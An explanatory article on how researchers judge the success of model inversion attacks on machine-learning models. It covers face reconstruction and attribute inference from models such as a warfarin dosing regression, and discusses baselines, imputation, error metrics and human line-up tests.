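# Judging model inversion attacks without ground truth: how reconstructed inputs are validated

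## What an inversion attack produces, and why no single answer is correct

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct private data, either the records the model learned from or an input that a user later gave it. The idea came from medicine, where a model that recommends doses of the drug Warfarin takes a patient's genetic marker as an input. An attacker who knows the patient's other details and the recommended dose can work backwards to the marker. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended inversion to face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, producing recognisable pictures of people from a name and access to the system. Much of the later research concerns faces.

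Anyone who trains a model on private photographs will want to know how much an inversion attack reveals and whether a proposed defence reduces the leak. Answering either question requires judging whether the reconstruction, the image or value the attack produces, is correct. For faces there is usually no single correct picture, so researchers rely on substitutes such as human judges, a second classifier or measured distances to real photographs.

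### The attack as a search

The target model, the trained model under attack, is usually a classifier, a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a confidence score for each class it can recognise. In face recognition, each class is a person. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 because the last step of the network converts a raw value $z_i$ for each class i into the score $\exp(z_i)/\sum_j \exp(z_j)$. If one class's score rises, the total of the others must therefore fall, and a face that resembles nobody in the training data still receives scores that add up to 1.

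Write $P_T(y|x)$ for the score that the target model T assigns to class y when the input is x. The simplest attack looks for the input with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x P_T(y|x)$$

Fredrikson and colleagues did this by gradient descent. The procedure starts from a blank image and computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels would raise the score fastest. It changes the pixels in that direction, optionally sharpens or denoises the result, and repeats until the score stops improving or passes a set level. They tried it on classifiers for 40 people, with images of about 10,304 pixels each.

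On larger networks the plain search works badly. It settles on the most confident input near its starting point, so the picture depends heavily on where the search began, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point out in their survey of reconstruction attacks. It may also end in an image that no one would take for a face. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, dealt with this by searching only among pictures that an image generator can make. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the general form of such attacks as

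$$w^* = \arg\min_w \left(-\log P_T(y|G(w)) + \lambda L_{prior}(w)\right)$$

Here G is the generator, a network that turns a list of numbers w (the latent code) into an image G(w). The attack adjusts w rather than editing the pixels directly. The term $-\log P_T(y|G(w))$ is the identity loss. It is zero when the target model gives class y a score of 1, about 0.7 at a score of 0.5, and 4.6 at a score of 0.01. $L_{prior}$ penalises unrealistic images, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In *The Secret Revealer*, the penalty comes from a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. The paper's attack starts from five random codes, takes 1,500 steps from each, and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

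The generator learns from public photographs of other people. It encodes the public prior, which is what the attacker knows from public data before accessing the target model. The generator produces plausible skin, eyes and lighting whether or not the target model has leaked any information, so a convincing face is not evidence that the attack worked.

Most of the faces come from two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA. FaceScrub is a list of web links to about 100,000 images of 530 people. Some links no longer work, and Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, could download only 48,579 images. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people. The private training set, which is the data the target model learned from, is available to the evaluator but not to the attacker. For CelebA, it usually includes only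 the 1,000 people with the most images, which comes to 30,038 images in the version used by Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. Set-ups can differ considerably even when they use the same collection. Kahla, Chen and colleagues, in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, trained their FaceScrub classifiers on 200 people and kept the other 330 as public data, so a result "on FaceScrub" may concern 200 classes or 530.

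### Three tasks that share the name

*Unstoppable Attack* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines inversion as regenerating data to represent "training data, input data, or sensitive attributes". These are three separate tasks, and the reference answer is missing in a different way in each.

When an attack targets input data, there is an original to recover. A user submits a photograph, the classifier returns its scores, and an attacker who obtains the scores tries to recover the photograph. Yang and colleagues define the task as finding, among all inputs that produce the observed scores, the one that is most probable given what the attacker knows about such images in general. That input need not be the original. In one of their examples, the original showed a face from the side. The attack returned a frontal face when given only the 10 or the 50 highest of the 530 scores, and recovered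 the side view when given 100. The frontal face looked clean, so an attacker without the original could not detect the error that an evaluator with the original would see at once.

When an attack aims to produce a picture of a class, the attacker has a name or a label and wants to know what that person looks like. Yang and colleagues define the candidates as all inputs whose score for the class "is high", which is a loose criterion. The private training set may hold dozens of photographs of the person (about 30 each in the 1,000-person CelebA subset), with different expressions, ages and haircuts. A good reconstruction might not closely match any of them and still be unmistakably that person.

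Researchers therefore speak of a "representative" image, but that word does not supply a reference either. Kahla and colleagues define it as the input for which the score of the intended class exceeds the next-highest score by the widest margin. This definition relies on the target model's output without using the training photographs. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its guidance on attacks against machine learning, says that inversion produces images semantically similar to the training data but "cannot directly reconstruct the training data of the model". Wen and colleagues also report that other researchers do not regard one representative sample per class as proper data reconstruction.

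Filling in a missing attribute is the easiest of these tasks to evaluate, because a guess either matches the true value or does not. The attacker knows most of a person's record and wants one more entry, such as a genetic marker or a yes-or-no survey answer. There are few possible values, so the attack can try them all and keep the one that best fits the model's output. NIST lists attribute inference as a separate attack, though early inversion work began with it. Checking a guess still requires the true records. Fredrikson and colleagues chose surveys with public data for that reason, writing that "without source data, we cannot evaluate the effectiveness of our attacks".

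Most of the difficulties discussed below arise when an attack reconstructs a picture of a class, because even an evaluator with the whole private training set has no single correct image to compare it with.

### What the attacker has to work with

Attacks also differ in how much of the target model the attacker can see. Kahla and colleagues distinguish three levels. In the white-box setting, the attacker has all the model's parameters and so can compute gradients. In the score-based setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the confidence scores. In the label-only setting, the model returns only the predicted class. Many papers call the score-based setting "black-box", and others also use the term for the label-only setting.

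Without gradients, the search is slower or has to work differently. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2015 face attack would have needed 50 to 80 days on its more complex networks if it had to estimate gradients from queries. Yang and colleagues avoid the search by running public faces through the target model and training a second network to turn the resulting scores back into faces. Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack queries points on a sphere around the current latent code, moves away from those that don't receive the target label, and enlarges the sphere once they all do.

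Attackers also differ in what they know about the data. Wen and colleagues distinguish attackers who have no data, similar data (the attacker knows that the training set contains human faces) or data from the same distribution, such as other images of a specific person. The last case matters for validation because, if the attacker already has pictures of the victim, a recognisable reconstruction may come mostly from those pictures rather than from the target model.

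### Many pictures for one set of scores

The experiments in *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) use colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each made up of 150,528 numbers. A classifier for the 530 people in FaceScrub returns 530 scores, and since these add up to one, only 529 can vary freely. The classifier discards information about the image, and an attacker cannot recover that information from the scores.

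The size of the loss follows from a standard result, which *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) proves for a single score. If a score varies smoothly with the d numbers of the input, the inputs that share one value of it form a surface of d − 1 dimensions, provided the gradient is nowhere zero on that surface. This is because, at any point on the surface, one can move in every direction except along the gradient without changing the score. Each further score removes one more direction if it varies independently of the rest. Fixing all 529 scores leaves 150,528 − 529 = 149,999 dimensions in which the picture can change without changing any score. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when, as here, the data do not determine a unique solution.

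Dimension counting alone does not show how different two images with the same scores can look. If all the alternatives were imperceptible variations on one portrait, it would not matter that the answer is not unique. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested how much such images can differ on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They started from a photograph of a goose and moved step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier, removing from each step the part that would change the "goose" score and adding a small correction to keep it high. They ended with an image that people see as a dog and that the classifier labels "goose" with very high confidence. The same procedure worked for every pairing of five arbitrary images, including a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver.

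In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) imposed a stricter condition. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. An image that matches at a late stage also matches at every stage after it, including the final classification. Human volunteers then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. For images matched at the latest stages, many of which looked like noise, the volunteers' performance fell close to chance, although the networks recognised these images as well as they did the originals.

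Neither experiment used face classifiers, and both searched over all possible pixel values. An attacker who uses a face generator searches only among faces, which rules out the noise and the disguised terriers. This restriction helps a lot in some settings. Yang and colleagues' attack produced recognisable faces from 530 scores, using only a public prior to narrow the choice. Their images, however, were greyscale and 64 by 64 pixels, so there were about 8 pixel values for each score, compared with 284 in the larger colour images. The reconstructed face can also be the wrong one. Ho and colleagues show generator-made reconstructions that receive high scores for the intended person but lack that person's visible features.

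The constraint is even weaker for the class picture. The attack needs only one of the 530 scores to be high, rather than all of them to match particular values, and this inequality need not reduce the dimension of the set of possible images.

### Why a high score is not evidence

An attacker cannot tell from the score alone whether the picture shows the right person. The search consisted of raising that score, so a high final value shows only that the optimisation worked.

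An attack can depend on the target model for more than its objective function. The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), a white-box attack that recent defence studies use as their standard test, has three stages, which Zhang and colleagues describe in *Confidently Wrong*. It first draws random faces from the generator and keeps those with the highest scores for the target class. It then optimises their latent codes using the target model's output. Finally, it applies random image transformations to the results and keeps those whose scores hold up best. This last stage removes pictures whose score depends on an exact arrangement of pixels, but it is not an independent check, because the scores still come from the target model.

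Label-only attacks have a cruder form of the problem. Kahla and colleagues' attack begins by drawing faces from the generator until the target model labels one of them as the target person. They note that this first face is almost never representative of that person.

White-box attackers try to maximize the same score as score-based attackers, but with better tools. Their access also gives them some further evidence. For example, Wen and colleagues describe DeepInversion, an attack that also compares its output with training-data statistics stored in certain network layers. Even the complete set of weights may not identify a single training set, since many data sets can fit one network. Score-based attacks are the hardest to check because the attacker has only a finely graded number that looks like a measure of success, and no independent evidence to check it against.

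Ho and colleagues give the failure a formal definition. Let $x_y$ be a real photograph of person y and $x_y^r$ the reconstruction. The reconstruction is a false positive if

$$T(x_y^r) = T(x_y) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_{oracle}(x_y^r) \neq f_{oracle}(x_y)$$

The target model assigns both images to y, but an ideal judge, the "oracle", would not identify them as the same person.

The score is sometimes informative. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues tracked an attack on an undefended face classifier, and the score rose as the reconstruction got closer to the real photographs. Against models with certain defences, the score rose sharply while the reconstruction's distance from the real photographs barely changed. An attacker who saw only the score would think both attacks had succeeded.

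### What the evaluator can check

To compute that distance, the researchers converted the reconstruction and every private photograph of the person into lists of features at each step, then recorded the gap between the reconstruction and the nearest photograph. They state that this quantity "is unavailable to the attacker" and serves only for analysis. An evaluator who holds the private training set can also show people real photographs and reconstructions side by side, or train a second classifier on the same data and measure attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions it assigns to the intended person.

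Evaluators still need a rule for what counts as a match. If they use the distance to the nearest photograph, they must choose which features to compare and how small the distance must be. Adding photographs of a person can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, so people with many photographs look easier to reconstruct. Averaging the distance over all the photographs would avoid this, but would penalise a reconstruction that closely matches only one of them. Fredrikson and colleagues chose a rule based on how the reconstruction would be used, under which the attack succeeds if the attacker can use it to pick the victim out of a set of faces. This is close to what a victim would worry about, but the result depends on who else is in the set.

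The definition of a false positive refers to an ideal judge that does not exist, and every rule of this kind is a substitute for that judge. Smith and colleagues score the same images with two evaluators and treat neither as ground truth. Wen and colleagues find no consensus on suitable metrics, or even on a formal definition of the attack. Liu and colleagues warn that an over-optimised, meaningless image may still score well on both attack accuracy and feature distance.

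A low rate of successful reconstruction may mean that the model is private, or, as Smith and colleagues put it, "it may simply reflect a failed attack". The evaluator measures a lower bound on the leak, which a stronger attack could raise.

### Error rates and the baseline guess

The errors of a judge, whether a person or a program, have standard names. Suppose an evaluator has 100 reconstructions, of which 60 show the intended person. A judge accepts 50 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40, for a total of 70.

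| Measure | What it divides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, also called recall | accepted likenesses ÷ all likenesses | 50 of 60, or 83% |
| False positive rate | accepted non-likenesses ÷ all non-likenesses | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Precision | accepted likenesses ÷ everything accepted | 50 of 70, or 71% |

A paper that reported only the judge's verdicts would give a success rate of 70%, which is close to the true 60% only by luck, since this judge passes half of the failures. To compute the rates in the table, the evaluator needs to know which 60 are genuine, and for class pictures that knowledge comes from another judge. A published false positive rate therefore always depends on who or what supplied the reference labels.

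Precision and recall also apply to an attack that guesses a missing attribute. Precision is the share of the attack's "Yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real "Yes" cases it finds.

Before these figures can show that the target model leaks information, they must also be compared with the baseline guess, which is the best guess an attacker could make without access to the model. Fredrikson and colleagues show why with a survey in which 332 people said whether they had ever cheated on a partner. Someone who knows only that most people answer "No" can always guess "No" and be right 82.9% of the time, but their recall is zero because they identify nobody who answered "Yes". An attack with 83% accuracy on this survey might therefore have extracted nothing from the model.

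The baseline is harder to set for faces. An attacker who starts from a name can often guess the person's sex, and perhaps something about their age or ancestry, then use the generator to produce a matching face without querying the target model. The fair comparison is with the best picture obtainable this way, scored by the same judge under the same rule. Picking one of 530 people at random is too weak a baseline, because it succeeds about 0.2% of the time and almost any attack beats that.

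## Inferring a missing attribute: the true value is known, yet accuracy misleads

When an attack guesses one missing entry in a person's record, an evaluator who holds the record can mark each guess right or wrong. It is harder to work out how many of the right guesses the attacker would have made without the target model. Researchers have disagreed about this since the first inversion experiment, the warfarin study.

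### The warfarin study

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little risks a stroke, and too much causes bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how much a patient needs. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues trained a linear regression (a weighted sum of a patient's attributes) on 2,644 patients to predict the stable dose, and held out another 853 for comparison.

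Their attacker can run the model but cannot see the training records. The attacker knows the patient's actual dose and either four basic attributes (age, race, height and weight) or everything except the two genotypes. The attacker also needs to know how common each attribute value is and how large the model's errors tend to be, which medical papers often publish.

The attack lists every complete record x that fits the known facts, runs each through the model f to get a predicted dose f(x), and gives it a weight:

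$$\text{weight}(x) = \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here y is the patient's actual dose, and π(y, f(x)) is a bell curve centred on the model's prediction f(x) that measures how likely the actual dose is given that prediction. Each $p_i(x_i)$ is the population frequency of one attribute value. The attacker adds up the weights of all candidates that share a genotype and guesses the genotype with the largest total. The attacker therefore picks a genotype that makes the model predict roughly the right dose and isn't too rare.

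Multiplying the frequencies treats the attributes as independent, although height and weight are clearly related. But when only the separate frequencies are known, independence is the assumption that adds the least to what is known, and under it no other method makes fewer errors on average.

Always guessing the most common genotype is right 36% of the time for VKORC1, while the attack was right up to 58% of the time. A regression trained directly to predict the genotype did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common genotype is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the directly trained regression did better. Raw accuracy therefore ranks the two genes in the wrong order, because the attack was right more often for CYP2C9, where access to the model barely helped.

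### Leaking patients or leaking medicine

The frequency guess is a weak baseline because it ignores the dose. Earlier research had found that the two genes, with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in warfarin dose. Anyone with a good dosing model could infer a likely genotype from a dose, even if the model was built from data on other patients. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites a 2016 post by Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, for the view that statistical inference of this kind is just "science" and no threat to privacy. On this view, the patient has no complaint against the model's owner, because they would have been just as exposed if they had refused to take part in the study.

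In the warfarin data, the attack was 3 points more accurate on patients in the training set than on the others for VKORC1, and 1.5 points for CYP2C9. The gap persisted across 100 different splits of the data. The model therefore leaked something about the training patients in particular, but this objection still covers roughly 19 of the 22 points gained on VKORC1, since the attack would gain those on people the model had never seen. Zhao, in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, later found a negligible difference in accuracy between training records and others, even on models that reveal whether a given record was in their training data.

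The reply is that exposure can harm people whether or not their own record caused it. Jayaraman and Evans credit Graham Cormode with arguing in 2011 that a population-level inference is a privacy risk if it allows more accurate guesses about an individual, even one who contributed no data. They accept McSherry's point when the population statistics are already public, because releasing the model then reveals nothing new. But the statistics are often not public, and the attacker gets them from the model.

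The two sides ask for different comparisons. Comparing the attack with a guess made without the model measures the harm of releasing the model. Comparing people inside and outside the training set measures the harm of contributing a record, which is the only harm a person can avoid by withholding their data.

Differential privacy addresses the second comparison. It adds calibrated noise so that any one record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which means a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Fredrikson and colleagues found that at ε of 1 or less, the gap between training patients and others disappeared. The attack's overall advantage on VKORC1 also fell, to about 5 points, presumably because the noise had blurred the link between genotype and dose that makes the model medically useful. In simulated clinical trials, doses from the noisy models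 raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard fixed starting dose.

### An attack that uses confidence scores

Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020), in *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models*, designed an attack that needs neither population frequencies nor the model's error statistics. One of their target models predicts how happy a person's marriage is from answers to the General Social Survey, a large American questionnaire. The sensitive answer is whether the person watched an X-rated film in the past year. The attacker knows the person's other answers, including the true level of marital happiness, and queries the model twice, once with "yes" filled in for the film question and once with "no". There are three cases:

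1. If only one of the two queries returns the true level of happiness, the attack picks the film answer used in that query.
2. If both return the true level, it picks the answer that gave the higher confidence score.
3. If both return a wrong level, it picks the answer that gave the lower confidence score.

Because the model was trained on the record with its real value, the attacker expects it to be right more often, and more confident when right, if that value is filled in. Under the third rule, the attacker also expects the real value to make the model less confident when it is wrong.

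The second data set, Adult, comes from the US census. The target model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the attacker wants to know whether the person is married. The researchers removed an attribute with values such as "husband" and "wife" because it would have revealed marital status. They trained a decision tree and a neural network on each data set, using 15,235 survey records and 35,222 census records. The later version of the work, *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022), uses three data sets and adds an attack that needs only the predicted labels and is as effective as the score-based one.

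### Measures that give no credit for the common answer

Only 19.8% of the people in the survey's training set answered "yes" to the film question, so always guessing "no" is 80.2% accurate, much as in the survey on cheating. Mehnaz and colleagues therefore reported precision, recall and two other measures alongside accuracy.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a sensitive value, and an attack flags 150 people, of whom 60 really have it. That makes 60 true positives (TP), 90 false positives (FP), 40 false negatives (FN) and 810 true negatives (TN). Accuracy is (60 + 810)/1,000, or 87%, which is worse than the 90% from always answering "no". Yet the attack has found 60 of the 100 people with the value, a recall of 60%. Its precision is 60/150, or 40%, compared with 10% for flagging people at random, so it puts the privacy of the people it flags at risk despite its lower accuracy.

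The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, has the opposite weakness. An attacker can get a respectable F1 by answering "yes" for everybody, because recall is then 100%. On the survey data this would give an F1 of 33.1%, almost the same as the 33.6% that the score-based attack achieved against the decision tree.

The G-mean avoids both tricks by multiplying recall by specificity, the share of people without the sensitive value whom the attack correctly leaves alone:

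$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\frac{TP}{TP+FN} \times \frac{TN}{TN+FP}}$$

Always giving the same answer makes one of the factors zero, and random guessing gives a G-mean of 0.5 at best. In the example, the G-mean is √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73.

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the guesses track the true values. It runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than random) to 1 (always right):

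$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

In the example this is (48,600 − 3,600)/107,121, or about 0.42.

The table gives the results for the two decision trees. The 2015 attack, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, weights each possible value by its population frequency. The last row, calculated from the counts Mehnaz and colleagues published, shows a simple rule they did not test.

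| Data and method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | G-mean | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: always "no" | 80.2% | none flagged | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Survey: 2015 attack | 77.7% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Survey: score-based attack | 61.3% | 25.4% | 49.4% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Census: always "single" | 52.0% | none flagged | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Census: 2015 attack | 61.3% | 88.1% | 22.4% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
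| Census: score-based attack | 70.3% | 86.0% | 45.4% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Census: "married" if income is over $50,000 | 70.1% | 86.2% | 44.8% | 0.65 | 0.44 |

On the survey, accuracy ranks the methods in reverse order. The 2015 attack has high accuracy because it almost always predicts "no". The score-based attack extracts only a little information, since 25.4% of the people it flags answered "yes", compared with 19.8% of everyone. Against the neural network, its Matthews coefficient was only 0.05, which Mehnaz and colleagues acknowledge is not significantly better than random guessing.

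The census result looks much stronger, but a simple rule based on income matches it to within a point on every measure (last row of the table). The rule labels everyone who earns more than $50,000 married and everyone else single. The attacker already knows each person's income bracket, which the attack needs to check the model's predictions, so the match casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that releasing the model gives an attacker a significant advantage. The attack follows nearly the same rule, labelling 99% of the high earners married and 99% of the low earners single. This would also explain why hiding other details, such as occupation and capital gains together, barely affected its performance.

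Someone using the income rule has to know that most high earners in the data are married. The attack can learn this from the model, but it is the sort of fact anyone could look up. The G-mean and the Matthews coefficient correct for an attacker who always gives the same answer or guesses at random, but not for one who makes a sensible guess from the rest of the record.

### Imputation as the baseline guess

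Statisticians have used imputation since the 1970s to fill gaps in survey data, predicting each missing entry from the known ones. An attacker can use it to guess a sensitive attribute t from the known attributes v, by picking the value of t with the highest probability Pr[t | v], estimated from similar records the attacker holds. Jayaraman and Evans use this as the baseline guess, training a neural network to make the predictions.

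They built two large data sets. Texas-100X has 925,128 hospital records, and its target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has about 1.7 million records, and its target model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000. They trained each target model on 50,000 records.

Their first comparison used plain accuracy on four attributes, two from each data set. Imputation beat their own implementation of the Mehnaz attack on three of them. For race in Census19, imputation was right 82% of the time and the Mehnaz attack 6%, while always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time. The Mehnaz attack did better only on gender in Census19, with 63% against 59% for imputation. The best attack overall, which multiplied the model's confidence score by the imputed probability, beat imputation by only 1 or 2 points on three attributes and by 5 points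 on Census19 gender.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether an attacker can confidently identify a few people with a rare value, which is the case that matters most. Jayaraman and Evans therefore took 10,000 people from the training set, used each method to rank them by how likely they were to have the sensitive value, and measured precision among the top 100. The sensitive value was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data (28% of records) and Asian race in the census data (6%). They also varied how many complete records the attacker held from the same population.

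They added a white-box attack. It uses records whose sensitive value is known to find the ten neurons whose activity correlates best with that value, then ranks new people by those neurons' activity. The table shows precision among the top 100 when each attack is combined with imputation by a small decision tree.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital data: imputation alone | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
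| Hospital data: with confidence scores | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Hospital data: with white-box access | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Census data: imputation alone | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Census data: with confidence scores | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Census data: with white-box access | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gains no clear advantage from the model, even with white-box access. With fewer records, white-box access helps a great deal, while the confidence scores help slightly, mostly within the margin of error. Without imputation, the scores did no better than random picking, at 0.28 and 0.05.

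The score-based attack ranks people by the model's confidence with "Hispanic" filled in, without comparing this to its confidence with "not Hispanic" filled in. People whose surgery is easy to predict will therefore rank high whatever their ethnicity. An attack that used the scores better might find more Hispanic people, so the result is weak evidence that scores are safe to release.

The imputation baseline is also unreliable when data are scarce. With 50 hospital records it did worse than random picking, and on the census data it did worse with 500 records than with 50. Some of the white-box attack's apparent gain therefore comes from comparing it with a poorly trained baseline. With 50 hospital records, it is fairer to compare the attack's 0.50 with the 0.28 from random picking, and the gain is still large.

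Even with 5,000 records, white-box access exposed some people whom imputation would have missed. On average, about 76 hospital patients were rated unlikely to be Hispanic by imputation but very likely by the white-box attack, and 51% of them were Hispanic. Jayaraman and Evans then removed the roughly 39 correctly identified patients from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 others were newly exposed. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 did not help either. The precision of the white-box attack alone stayed at 0.49 on the hospital data with 5,000 records, and it was 0.48 on people outside the training set.

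These tests support McSherry's description of the attack as learning facts about the population. They also show why this is little comfort to the people concerned, since withholding their records does not protect them. With warfarin, by contrast, the same ε did suppress the attack, which suggests that differential privacy hides an attribute only when the noise happens to destroy the correlation the attack relies on.

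### Reporting the gain over a prior

In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, such as lists of the features that mattered most. They recommend that studies of attribute inference normalise accuracy by the prior, meaning what the attacker could guess beforehand, and compare it with the accuracy of guesses based on correlated attributes as well as on the most common value. Studies should also keep the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries fixed, so that any difference comes from the extra information under test. Formal bounds on reconstruction also limit an attacker's success relative to a prior.

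One simple way to normalise is to divide the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{attack} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

For VKORC1 this gives (0.58 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 34%, and for CYP2C9 about zero, which ranks the two genes correctly. But normalised accuracy still misleads when the sensitive value is rare. The invented attack that found 60 of 100 people would score −30%. The same formula gives 33% when applied to the attack's precision, with the 10% precision of random flagging as the baseline.

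The result also depends on how many records the baseline attacker has. For the white-box attack on the hospital data, the normalised gain in precision is about 5%, within the margin of error, over a baseline attacker with 5,000 records. The gain is about 31% over one with 50 records, who can do no better than pick at random.

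## Faces judged by people and by similarity to the original picture

Most people are good at recognising faces, so an evaluator can ask them whether a reconstruction looks like the victim. Their judgment is useful because a picture of a person, unlike a genotype, has no true value to check it against. When the attack targets a photograph that a user submitted, the evaluator can also calculate how much the reconstruction differs from the original. This costs less than asking people, but the two methods often give different results.

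### The 2015 line-up test

Fredrikson and colleagues tested their face attack on the AT&T Laboratories Cambridge database, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Lighting and expressions vary, and some people appear both with and without glasses. The researchers trained on seven photographs of each person and held back three.

The attack targeted three classifiers. Softmax regression, the simplest, computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each person and converts the sums into confidence scores. The multilayer perceptron adds a hidden layer of 3,000 units between the pixels and the scores. The stacked denoising autoencoder has two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units, and each layer is trained to compress its input into a code from which it can rebuild that input.

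The attacker knew only the person's label and ran a gradient search for at most 5,000 steps. On the autoencoder, the search adjusted the codes of the first hidden layer instead of the pixels. After each step, it decoded the code into a picture, removed noise, sharpened the result and encoded it again.

| Target model | Classification error | Time per face | Average steps | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
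| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 | sharp, recognisable features |
| Multilayer perceptron | 4.2% | 1,299 seconds | 3,096 | faint outline of the features |
| Denoising autoencoder | 3.3% | 693 seconds | 4,729 | blurred |

These white-box runs used exact gradients. For softmax regression, an attacker who estimated the gradients from confidence scores alone got pictures that looked identical to the white-box ones, in about a minute each.

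Fredrikson and colleagues then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction next to photographs of five people and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not among them. In 80% of the tasks, the five included the target, shown in a photograph the model had not trained on. The other faces were chosen at random. In 10% of the tasks, a real photograph replaced the reconstruction, to check how well workers could match faces at all. Three workers saw each set of images. Workers earned 8 cents per task and another 5 cents for a correct answer, and usually took less than 40 seconds.

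For softmax regression, workers answered correctly in 75% of tasks, and identified the target up to 87% of the time when the target was present. (The paper's introduction gives an average above 80%.) The rates for the other two models appear only in a chart without printed numbers. According to the text, workers did worse on these models but still at least twice as well as random guessing among the six answers, which would be right about 17% of the time.

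"Skilled" workers reached almost 95% on softmax regression, but the researchers defined these as workers who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. If those tasks were from the same experiment, as the wording suggests, the group would score well even if skill played no part. For example, if every worker did five tasks with a 75% chance of getting each one right, those who passed the cut-off would have four or five right answers and average about 88%. Much of the rise from 75% to 95% could therefore come from the selection.

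### How much a face must reveal to pass

The test has two strengths that many later evaluations lack. The target's photograph came from outside the training data, so a match shows a likeness to the person and not just to one training picture. The attack also began from a blank image and used no generator trained on other faces, so the features in the reconstructed face came from the target model.

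The overall success rate doesn't show how often workers picked a face from a line-up that didn't include the target. The target was present in 80% of line-ups, so an overall rate of 75% could mean that workers were right 75% of the time whether or not the target was there. It could also mean that they found the target 87% of the time but correctly rejected only 27% of the line-ups without it.

A line-up of five is also an easy test. Suppose a reconstruction shows only some general traits, such as a beard and a narrow face, that a share q of people have. A worker who guesses among everyone in the line-up with those traits picks the target with probability

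$$\frac{1-(1-q)^5}{5q}$$

If one person in 14 has the traits (q = 0.07), this comes to 87%, the rate given above for softmax regression. Workers could therefore reach that rate with a picture that would still fit about 37 of the 530 people in FaceScrub. The reconstructions may have revealed more than this, since real workers make mistakes even with good pictures.

The experiment also had no baseline task that used a typical face drawn without the target model. Its control tasks used real photographs, which show the best that workers could do. If a typical face conveyed only the person's sex, and half the people in the database shared it, workers would pick the target 39% of the time when the target was present. That is about twice the 20% they would get by choosing one of the five faces at random, so doing "twice as well as guessing" is weak evidence that the two more complex models leaked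 anything specific to a person.

Researchers still use the line-up to test related attacks. *LBFTI* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds faces from templates, the lists of features that face-recognition systems store. In its online questionnaire, people match reconstructions to originals and choose the most similar reconstruction for a given original.

Many inversion studies simply print sample pictures and let readers judge. Fredrikson and colleagues did this when they tried rounding the confidence scores as a defence. They found that rounding to the nearest 0.05 stopped the attack from producing a recognisable face. Wen and colleagues object that such inspection gives no number and depends on who is looking.

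### Turning scores back into the input photograph

Yang and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognised the 530 people in FaceScrub with 85.7% accuracy. Their inversion network, G, turns a list of intercepted scores back into a picture.

To train it, the attacker runs a public photograph a through the target model F, passes the scores to G, and compares the resulting picture with a. Training adjusts G to reduce the squared difference between them, averaged over many photographs:

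$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_a \left\| G(F(a)) - a \right\|^2$$

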